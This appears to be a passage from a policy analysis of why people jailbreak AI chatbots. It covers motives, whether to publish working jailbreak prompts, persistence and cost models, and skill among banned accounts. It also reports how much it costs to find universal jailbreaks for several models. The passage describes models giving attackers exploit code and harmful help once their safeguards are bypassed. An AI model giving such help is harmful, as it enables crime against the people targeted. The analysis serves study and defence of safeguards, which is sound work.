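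The argument from capability is much stronger for biology than for most other violence. People carried out shootings and bombings long before chatbots existed, so a lack of expert advice was never much protection against them. Lack of skill may have been the main protection against biological weapons, so even partial help from a model could matter a great deal. Providers therefore have good reason to keep stricter filters on biology than on other subjects, even though these annoy many honest biologists.

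Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological help only to verified users. Verification should keep out most lone attackers, who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. It would be less effective against a state programme, whose scientists could hold real posts at real institutes and sincerely believe they were working on a vaccine.

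## Mixed motives, changes of motive and reuse by others

Jailbreakers are hard to sort by motive because they may have several motives at once, their motives may change, and other people may use their results for different purposes. The same problems arise with a scientist who works at a state laboratory partly for the salary and partly because they think it is developing a vaccine. A few years later, the scientist may have lost faith in the vaccine and stayed only for the salary. Meanwhile, the results may go to a weapons unit that the scientist has never heard of, and even a correct account of the scientist's motives would reveal nothing about that unit.

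### Main and contributing motives

In the UK survey, about 45 percent of the people who had tried to get past a refusal gave more than one reason. Hackers had mixed reasons long before chatbots. *Malicious User Experience Design Research for Cybersecurity* (2018) summarises Orly Turgeman-Goldschmidt's interviews with 54 Israeli hackers, who named fun, curiosity, power, economic justice, revenge and the ease of hacking.

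A list like this doesn't show which reasons mattered most, but the subtraction test can help. If someone would stop after losing a particular reward, that reward was a main motive. If they would carry on, but less often or in a different way, it was a contributing one. Some people would stop after losing either of two rewards, so ranking the two makes no sense.

The test gives the wrong result for ease, the last item on the Israeli list. Many people would give up hacking if it became difficult, but ease only helps them get what they want. The test works only for things the person hopes to get.

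Contributing motives can be easy to see. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September 2026 report sold stolen payment cards through a website whose address imitated the French national police's. Anthropic believes the name was branding rather than a way to trick victims, so it was presumably a joke. The joke was only a contributing motive, since the thief could have sold the same cards under a duller name but would have had little reason to run the shop without customers.

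The extortionist who claimed bug bounties from two victims was probably motivated only by money, since both the bounties and the ransoms offered it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the attacker would have continued without the money.

Pliny's refusal of paid work suggests that money isn't his main motive. It is harder to test whether he is motivated by recognition, because he has had an audience for years. If providers dropped all their rules, he would presumably stop, but that wouldn't show which motive had driven him, because he would lose the challenge, the grievance and the admiration at the same time.

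### From games to crime

Jenna Burrell of Data & Society described much of the jailbreaking she saw as "playful hacker behavior", but warned in Fortune (2023) that it could have less playful uses. People who jailbreak for fun could turn to crime, or criminals could use their methods.

The closest research on players who turn to crime is about young hackers. For *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), the UK's National Crime Agency debriefed offenders and reviewed its own intelligence and academic studies. The BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* reported that many offenders had started on websites about game cheats and modifications. Professional Security reported that they mainly wanted to complete a challenge and prove themselves to their peers, and that money was not necessarily a priority. The average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was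 17, compared with 39 in its fraud cases.

If this is right, some of these people went from play to crime without changing their motive. A boy might write a cheat to impress other players, and later break into a company's network to impress other hackers. Sorting people by motive would put him in the same type both times and would not show when he became dangerous.

The agency acknowledged that it had debriefed relatively few people. The police had also already found these people, and they were talking to officers. The blogger Dissent (2017) reports in *Young cyber criminals motivated by peer respect and accomplishment* that one member of a hacking group that sold attack tools said a police warning would have made him stop, which he may have meant but which is easy to say afterwards.

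A follow-up, the National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), found broadly the same routes and described the first step in more detail. Another player knocks a young gamer offline with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a connection with traffic until it fails. The victim learns how this works, hires a similar tool, and uses it for revenge or to win. Of 67 young people linked to such attacks, eight (12 percent) went on to more serious computer crimes.

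The agency thought it "likely" (a probability of 55 to 75 percent in its vocabulary) that belonging and admiration were a key motive for going further. It was less confident, at 40 to 50 percent, that an interest in technology was the main driver. It also seems unsure how many young gamers knew they were breaking the law. In different places it writes that most, some or a minority of those who hired attack tools didn't know. The number matters because someone who thinks an attack is part of the game hasn't decided to become a criminal.

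Gaming is a very weak predictor of offending. The agency cites a finding that 72 percent of British children aged 12 to 15 played games online. Even if every offender of that age played, the offending rate among players would be at most about 1.4 times the rate among all children that age (1 ÷ 0.72). If one child in 1,000 offends, at most about 1.4 players in 1,000 do.

Most young people who come into contact with the police over computer crime don't seem to go further, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) checked police records for 1,041 people who entered its prevention programme between December 2017 and April 2025. Six of them (0.58 percent) had a proven computer crime after their referral, and 144 (13.8 percent) had a proven offence of any kind.

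The agency compares the 0.58 percent with a rate of 1.14 percent from a survey of teenagers, and concludes that participants committed further computer crimes at about half the survey rate. But the survey counted what teenagers admitted, while police records include only what somebody detected and proved. The agency's 95 percent confidence interval, 0.3 to 1.3 percent, also includes 1.14. Some participants had nearly eight years to reoffend and others only about five months. The agency does not claim that the programme caused anyone to stop.

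These figures can't be applied to jailbreaking. The 67 young people had already taken part in illegal attacks, whereas someone who gets a chatbot to write an obscene limerick usually hasn't broken any law. No study appears to have followed hobbyist jailbreakers to see how many become criminals or paid testers. Some people do move towards paid work. Pliny, for instance, started among friends and later did some paid red teaming, but he kept publishing, so he seems to have added a motive without giving up the old ones.

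The Chinese-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report comes closest to a case of young people getting into serious hacking with the help of a language model. The group used Claude to search network device software for weaknesses, write code to exploit them and test that code on laboratory copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about) in one month. Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says two undergraduates ran the operation.

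One of the two students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking, which looks more like an early career than a hobby that went wrong. Anthropic doesn't explain how either student joined or what they wanted, and it reports no earlier period of playful jailbreaking. The case shows that students can do this work with Claude, but it isn't evidence that play leads to crime.

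A person's goal can also change while the motive stays the same. The Russian-speaking extortionists who hoped for up to $2.5 million from one victim had been breaking into hotel-booking and financial companies. They then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to get access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach it failed. A better model would presumably have helped them steal more, so money could explain both goals, although some hackers would enjoy getting into a secret model for its own sake.

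Chatbots may not replace the social side of becoming a criminal. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to crime forums valued the company and shared identity as much as the knowledge, and that members shunned the idea of talking to an AI instead. This fits the National Crime Agency's emphasis on belonging, and suggests that learning to hack from a chatbot would give many beginners only part of what they want.

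Crime can also stop being fun. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many people working for businesses that rent out attack tools were underpaid, bored and overworked. Someone who joined for the challenge would then have to leave or find another reason to stay, such as money.

### What happens to a published prompt

Criminals who can copy a jailbreak don't have to recruit the person who found it. A hobbyist who posts a prompt for praise can't control who uses it, and neither can someone like David McCarthy, who runs a server where jailbreakers meet.

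*Do Anything Now* collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and sorted them into 131 groups of similar prompts, which it calls "communities". Only 28 accounts had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, so a few dedicated authors may have supplied many casual users. Five prompts got forbidden answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 95 percent of the time, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

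These results are now out of date, since members of crime forums complain that jailbreaks seldom last longer than a week. Hughes and colleagues report that jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums in the first half of 2026, but that the methods had become more elaborate. A method that involves several programs and more than one model is harder for a beginner to copy, and easier to get wrong, than a paragraph of text.

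Some researchers assume that beginners choose popular prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulates novices who pick prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat in proportion to each prompt's net votes. The assumption is plausible, and if it's right, a few prompts dominate for a while before others replace them, so providers could stop most novices by blocking the current favourites. But people could vote for a prompt for any reason, including that it was funny, and the study didn't observe what criminals chose.

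There is direct evidence that some malicious users copy published prompts. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes the jailbreak attempts Google found against its Gemini model as basic and says they used publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reports that there were only a "handful" of cases, one of which involved an APT, the industry's term for a persistent and usually state-backed hacking group. According to Fortune (2025), one group tried several published prompts to get attack code.

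This shows that people the finders may never have thought of use their prompts, but it isn't evidence that the prompts helped. The small number doesn't prove that such copying is rare either, because Google can easily recognise a well-known prompt but may miss one that an attacker has reworded or found privately.

People who copy a jailbreak prompt might have been able to write a working one themselves. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people with varied backgrounds to make their own jailbreaks, and even inexperienced participants often succeeded. The researchers then built a system that used an AI assistant to rewrite failed prompts, and it turned 729 of 766 (95 percent) into prompts that got harmful content.

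Publishing a jailbreak would add little if almost anyone could write one, but it could do more harm as safeguards improve. Yu and colleagues tested models from 2023, including GPT-3.5, but participants in a bounty spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's later filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Publishing a prompt that got past those filters would give it to many people who could not have found it themselves.

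### Whether to publish

People who favour publishing jailbreaks argue that public embarrassment makes providers fix the weaknesses faster, and that users deserve to know how easily safeguards fail. The researcher who says Anthropic left a reported jailbreak working for months has good reason to distrust reporting jailbreaks privately. Publication also lets other researchers check whether a fix works.

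Opponents of publishing the prompt reply that criminals can use it as soon as it appears, before the safeguard is repaired. They can also point out that a reporter can tell the public that a safeguard failed without printing the prompt. This is a strong objection to publishing the prompt itself, but a weak one to reporting that it exists.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Suppose that five people a day misuse a jailbreak that they found for themselves. If someone reports it privately, those five misuses a day continue until it is repaired. If someone publishes it instead, the five continue and, from the second day until the repair, another 100 people a day misuse it too.

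| What the finder does (invented figures) | Time to repair | Misuses before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it privately | 30 days | 150 |
| Reports it privately | 90 days | 450 |
| Publishes it | 1 day | 5 |
| Publishes it | 3 days | 215 |
| Publishes it | 10 days | 950 |

With these figures, if the provider would take 30 days to act on a private report, publishing does less harm only if it gets the jailbreak repaired within about 2.4 days. If the provider would take 90 days, the limit rises to about 5.2 days. The result would change completely if 100 people a day were already finding the jailbreak on their own, or if publication attracted only two more.

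Good measurements of repair time are scarce. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that repairs weaknesses every 24 hours. Someone who found a universal jailbreak might then get only a few useful answers before the repair, because they would spend most of their time on other parts of the plan. That assumption is reasonable for someone who has to buy materials and run experiments between questions, but much less so for data thieves such as the ShinyHunters affiliates, who sometimes needed only a few hours.

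Ordinary software has a further delay, because users remain exposed until they install the repair. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long repairs to Linux, the system underneath Android, took to reach Android. The median was 21.5 days for the monthly releases of Android's common core and 181 days for eight combinations of a flaw and a Pixel phone, none of which had a repair within 60 days. Meanwhile, attackers can learn about the flaw from the public repair. Anthropic lists racing to exploit such flaws among the habits of opportunistic criminals.

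A provider that hosts its own model can avoid this delay by changing the model or its filters for everyone at once. Publishing a jailbreak after a repair is therefore much safer for hosted models than for phones, provided that the repair also stops reworded versions of the jailbreak. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone use it, and people who want the jailbreak will keep the old version. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model can still inform the public, but the developer can't repair the copies that people already have.

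The dispute hardly arises when a jailbreak is easy to find. The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak that Willison describes was little more than a request to fix some code, so keeping it secret would not have stopped many people from finding it.

Providers have most of the evidence that could settle the other cases. After someone publishes a prompt, a provider can search its records for the same text and close variants, see how soon other people began using them, and check how many of their accounts it later banned for serious misuse. It could compare how long it took to fix published jailbreaks with how long it took to fix privately reported ones of similar difficulty. It could also count how many people had found the same jailbreak before it became public. Providers could publish these figures without publishing any prompts.

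Outsiders could get a rougher measure from criminal markets. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of sexual images made with jailbroken or poorly guarded models could indicate how well some safeguards work. One seller charged $1 a picture in 2023. If prices fell soon after someone published a jailbreak for an image model and recovered after the flaw was fixed, that would be fairly good evidence that the sellers or their customers had been using the jailbreak.

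## How far motive predicts persistence, skill and harm

Motive should help predict persistence, meaning how much time, money and repeated effort a person spends before giving up. Someone who pays $1 for a forbidden picture would probably not spend a week jailbreaking a model to get it, but an extortionist who hopes for $1.5 million might. It is less obvious that motive predicts skill or how much harm results.

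### When people give up

A person has reason to try again as long as *pV* > *c*, where *p* is how likely they think the next try is to succeed, *V* is how much success is worth to them, and *c* is the burden of the try, including time, money and the risk of a ban or an arrest. Each failure usually lowers *p*.

Suppose the bank clerk values a sample scam message at $20, and each rewording takes 30 seconds, or about 17 cents of working time. If the clerk thinks the next try has a 2 percent chance of working, it is worth 40 cents, and the clerk should go on. After a run of failures, the clerk may lower that estimate to 0.5 percent. The next try is then worth only 10 cents, and writing the message by hand makes more sense.

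Motives affect *V* in different ways. The clerk's answer is worth no more than it would take to get it elsewhere. A reputation-seeker's reward shrinks once someone else breaks the model first, and a tester's depends on whether the provider pays for the report or fixes the flaw. For a seller of access, *V* is the income until the next repair. For an extortionist, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1.5 million is worth $1,500. In a state operation, superiors decide what success is worth and pay staff to keep trying, whether or not the staff care. People planning violence may not value success in money, but they can still abandon one chatbot for another without giving up the plan.

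People who jailbreak for fun enjoy the attempt itself and may continue with almost no hope of success, so the rule fits them only if their enjoyment is added to the left-hand side. They stop when they get bored, and an outsider can hardly predict when that will be.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a hypothetical developer that estimates risk by first asking experts how much time novices would be willing to spend on causing large-scale harm. The answers form a "willingness to pay" distribution, because some people would give up after two weeks and others would continue for much longer. The developer then estimates how the chance of success rises with time spent, and how many extra hours the safeguards add. A safeguard helps if it raises the time needed above what most of these people would spend.

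The method could use a separate distribution for each motive, but someone would have to estimate them from little evidence. Hobbyists mostly stopped within an afternoon, while some paid testers have spent weeks on one jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the extortionists who wanted an unreleased Claude model tried more than a dozen routes to it. The UK survey counted people who had tried once and people who had tried several times, but those counts are not broken down by motive.

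The time a jailbreak takes also depends on how well the provider protects the material. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests in which a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

### What persistence buys

If each try independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for 10 tries and 95 percent for 300.

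Real tries are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated tries at mathematical problems and at jailbreaks. For any single request, the chance of failing every try fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average across all requests fell much more slowly, because some requests almost never succeeded. One small model, Llama 3 8B, didn't show this slower pattern, and it also lacked this group of very hard requests.

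The invented example below shows how much this matters. In the right-hand column, half the requests have a 2 percent chance of success per try and the other half never succeed, so the average chance on the first try is still 1 percent.

| Tries | Every request has a 1% chance | Half have a 2% chance, half are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 49.9% |

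The columns barely differ after ten tries, so a short test couldn't distinguish the two safeguards. After 300 tries, one has almost certainly failed and the other has held half the time. In the second case, someone who has failed 50 times should put the chance that the request is possible at only about 27 percent, which lowers the next try's chance of success to about 0.5 percent. A sensible person seeking a modest reward would stop around then.

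People notice which wordings came close and build on them, so the fiftieth try can be much better than the first. Providers also react, and a repair can make a nearly successful method useless overnight. In the safety case, the developer first suspends, then warns and finally bans a user who keeps making suspicious requests, and identity checks make it hard to open another account. Bans would interrupt the developer's own tests, so its testers keep their accounts. The developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time that replacing the account would have taken to their total.

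Automation weakens the link between motive and persistence. A program can send 300 rewordings of a request while its owner sleeps, so each try takes almost no effort and even someone acting on a whim may make 300 of them. The main deterrent is then the risk of a ban, which matters more to a tester with a verified account than to a thief using somebody else's key.

### Skill in 832 banned accounts

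The most detailed evidence about attackers' skill comes from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

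| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the user, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how much the interface lets the user automate |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Skill was a weak guide to risk. Guru and colleagues took technical sophistication out of the risk score so that it would not be correlated with itself. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, which means the two shared about 8 percent of their variation. Removing it also barely changed the accounts' ranking.

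The number of techniques was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

The riskiest users were more likely to use Claude inside a network they had already broken into. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network, but this technique was the strongest sign of high risk. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most users were at an earlier stage, and 560 had Claude help them write malware. The espionage group GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, but GTG-1002 stood out because it had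 Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also point to a change in what people asked for. Searching a breached system for user accounts became 8.9 percent more common, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent. This fits a real shift towards riskier work, but it could also have happened because Anthropic became better at noticing work inside networks, which would have brought more people doing such work into the sample.

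The finding about lateral movement may also partly result from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring, so accounts that did it could hardly have scored low. Outsiders can't recalculate the provider's score because they don't have the accounts' records.

The correlation of 0.28 probably understates the importance of skill. Claude graded the users' sophistication from their prompts and tools, so an expert who delegates a job in one short sentence can look like a beginner. Random grading errors also weaken the correlation. If half the variation in the grades were random error, for example, the true correlation would be about 0.40.

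The other reason is that everyone in the sample had done enough to get banned. Height is a poor predictor of who scores most in a professional basketball league because short people rarely get into the league. Similarly, a beginner whose attack failed may never have attracted an investigator's attention. Some experts are probably missing too. Law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that capable attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic is watching.

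The study doesn't sort accounts by motive, so it can't show whether motive predicts skill. Clear intent adds to an account's threat score, but a spy, a thief and a hacktivist can all clearly intend to break into the same network. To test the link, Anthropic could have investigators record each account's likely motive and how sure they are of it, then check how well motive predicts skill and the rest of the score.

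The individual cases suggest that motive would predict skill poorly. Undergraduates took part in espionage, and a single political hacker broke into at least 14 organisations. People who jailbreak for fun include research scientists and complete beginners. Paid testers are a partial exception, but only because providers choose them for their experience.

### How much harm to expect

One way to compare groups of attackers is to multiply five quantities:

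expected harm = people × tries per person × chance that a try succeeds × chance that someone uses the output harmfully × damage per harmful use

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a version with four of these, leaving out the chance of harmful use because everyone in their scenarios is already an attacker. They first estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack with little or no AI, then how AI would change each quantity. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates for more of the scenarios.

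AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single quantity accounted for the increase. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage than about the probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but the method is still useful for finding which unknown matters most.

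In an invented case, two groups want the same dangerous instructions. One has 100,000 curious people who try five times each, and the other has ten people who intend violence and try 50 times each. Every try has a 10 percent chance of success, so the curious group gets 50,000 answers and the violent group gets 50. If one in five of the violent group's answers leads to an attack, and each attack does $1 million of damage, the result is ten attacks and $10 million of damage.

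The curious group does damage only when someone else misuses an answer that has leaked.

| Share of the curious group's answers that someone uses harmfully | Harmful uses | Damage from the curious group | Damage from the violent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 500 | 100 | $100 million | $10 million |

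The comparison therefore depends on what happens to the curious group's answers afterwards, which nobody seems to have measured. The number of violent people is also uncertain, but even with 100 of them instead of ten, the two groups would do equal damage at one in 500. The true share could easily be thousands of times smaller, or it could be larger if a few screenshots spread widely.

Some of the simplifications exaggerate the danger from curiosity. Most curious people ask for something less serious than bomb instructions. If only one in 100 of the answers they received was dangerous, someone would have to misuse one in 50 of those dangerous answers for the groups to be equally dangerous. The formula also overstates how much the AI helps attackers, because it counts attacks by people who could have found the same text with a search engine.

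The formula also makes the violent group look worse than it is by treating every success as a new opportunity. Someone who needs one set of instructions gains little from getting it five times. If only each person's first success counts, about 41,000 of the curious people and nearly all ten of the violent people get the instructions. The violent group then carries out about two attacks, and the curious group does as much damage if someone misuses one in 20,000 of its answers.

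Motive is a good predictor of one term in the formula, whether the person who got the answer will use it to hurt someone. It predicts the total less well because it is much less useful for estimating how many people share the motive, what they asked for, or who else will read the answer.

### The motives compared

The table compares the motives on all three outcomes. "Measured" means somebody counted or estimated the figure from records. "Reported" means attackers, researchers or companies described it in particular cases. "Inferred" means it follows from what the person wants, without direct evidence.

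| Motive | Persistence | Skill | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and play | Mostly 15 minutes to an afternoon per attack (reported) | Beginners to research scientists (reported) | Low unless someone else uses the output (inferred) |
| Reputation | High just after a launch, then falling (inferred) | High among the best known (reported) | Depends on who copies the prompt (inferred) |
| One refused answer | Low if the answer is available elsewhere (inferred) | That of ordinary users (inferred) | Usually low (inferred) |
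| Objection on principle | Lasting, since the grievance remains (inferred) | High among toolmakers, low among their users (inferred) | Depends on who uses the altered models (inferred) |
| Security research and paid testing | About 26 hours per active participant in one bounty (measured) | Often expert (reported) | Low unless a jailbreak leaks (inferred) |
| Selling access | As long as income exceeds the cost of new bypasses (inferred) | Sometimes little more than a cheap key and a known jailbreak (reported) | Depends on the customers (inferred) |
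| Fraud and extortion | Weeks of attacks on many targets (reported) | Mixed, with AI doing much of the work (reported) | Mass data theft and deceived customers (reported) |
| Copying a rival's model | More than 12,000 test requests by one lab (measured) | High (inferred) | Commercial losses, exposed customer data (reported) |
| State service | Until the orders change (inferred) | Undergraduates to professional spies (reported) | Stolen secrets, surveillance of critics (reported) |
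| Political attack | A month in one campaign (reported) | One person could attack 42 targets (reported) | Exposure of people's political opinions (reported) |
| Personal violence | Days in one case, months in another (reported) | Little jailbreaking skill needed on many chatbots (reported) | Deaths and injuries, with the chatbot's part often unclear (reported) |
| Sexual gratification or humiliation | Low if an unguarded app will do (inferred) | Low with a ready-made tool (reported) | Severe for a real person shown (inferred) |

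The figure of 26 hours comes from dividing the estimated 4,720 hours spent on Anthropic's private bounty by its roughly 183 active participants. Like the count of 12,000 requests, it comes from a single group and may not apply to others with the same motive. Both measured entries concern persistence, which providers can see in their logs. Harm happens elsewhere, often months later, and a provider may never connect it with a conversation.

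The reported entries are also less comparable than they look, because hobbyists described their own habits to interviewers, whereas Anthropic selected its criminal and state cases for being notable. A typical fraudster may give up as quickly as a typical hobbyist, but one who did wouldn't appear in a threat report.

### Whether motive now matters more than skill

In the past, many people who wanted to carry out a serious cyberattack lacked the skill. If models now supply that skill, whether someone does harm will depend more on motive. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that investigators can therefore no longer use an attack's sophistication to guess who is behind it. Mishcon de Reya similarly says that the need for skill used to keep most attackers out, and that this barrier is weakening.

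There is good evidence that models can supply expertise. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic adds that such attackers often don't understand the systems they steal from. In biology, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet.

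But those non-experts had been given a model that would help them. An attacker may first have to get past a safeguard, which takes a different skill. Anthropic's proposed severity scale scores the two separately, and a jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other. An expert in computer networks may be bad at jailbreaking, and someone who excels at jailbreaking may not recognise a working attack.

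Breaking the safeguards on some models now takes a lot of this second skill. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of the first system in ten minutes. Developing a new one for the second took more than seven hours. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. The Decoder reports that the institute's experts spent six hours on a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks with GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

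A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would stop almost everyone who is merely curious, but seven hours is less than one working day for a professional. The institute has also found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost in money instead. In July 2026 it ran the same automated attacks against four models, combining known jailbreak techniques in several hundred thousand prompts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak that worked across every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

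Those figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. On some models, real expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so skill made a difference even with a toolkit to do the searching. The $14,000 figure applies only to FAR.AI's method. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 records that British government testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked those particular attacks before release.

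Other results suggest that the best-protected models are much harder to misuse. In Anthropic's automated tests, attempts to get help with offensive cyber tasks succeeded 5.4 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6 percent on Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex, realistic ones. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes only one case of misuse of Fable or the related Mythos models, which involved copying. This evidence is limited because Fable 5 was public for only part of the period and many attackers could do what they wanted with an older Claude model.

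If a jailbreak costs $14,000, the stopping rule suggests that curious people, annoyed clerks and most protesters would give up. An extortionist hoping for $1.5 million would need only about a 1 percent chance of getting it to justify the expense. A state could easily afford it. The novice in the safety case, who has less than $30,000, would have to risk about half of it or more before buying any materials. Motive therefore still matters when safeguards are strong, because they deter most people with weak motives and leave those who have a strong motive and either skill or money.

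At $58, lack of skill or money stops hardly anyone, and the claim that motive matters more is much more convincing. FAR.AI also points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards got in its way. For most purposes, then, the skill an attacker needs depends on the least protected model that is good enough for the job.

The weakest model is often an open-weight one. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested a range of models with 1,849 prompts seeking forbidden help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave such help 44 percent of the time. Every leading closed model stayed under 16 percent, and the best two under 1 percent.

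An attacker who can't jailbreak the best closed model can use a less capable open one, or wait several months for an open model that does the same work. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Waiting defeats the purpose for someone seeking a reputation, and an extortionist loses several months of income, but someone with a lasting grudge or a government with a long-term plan may lose very little.
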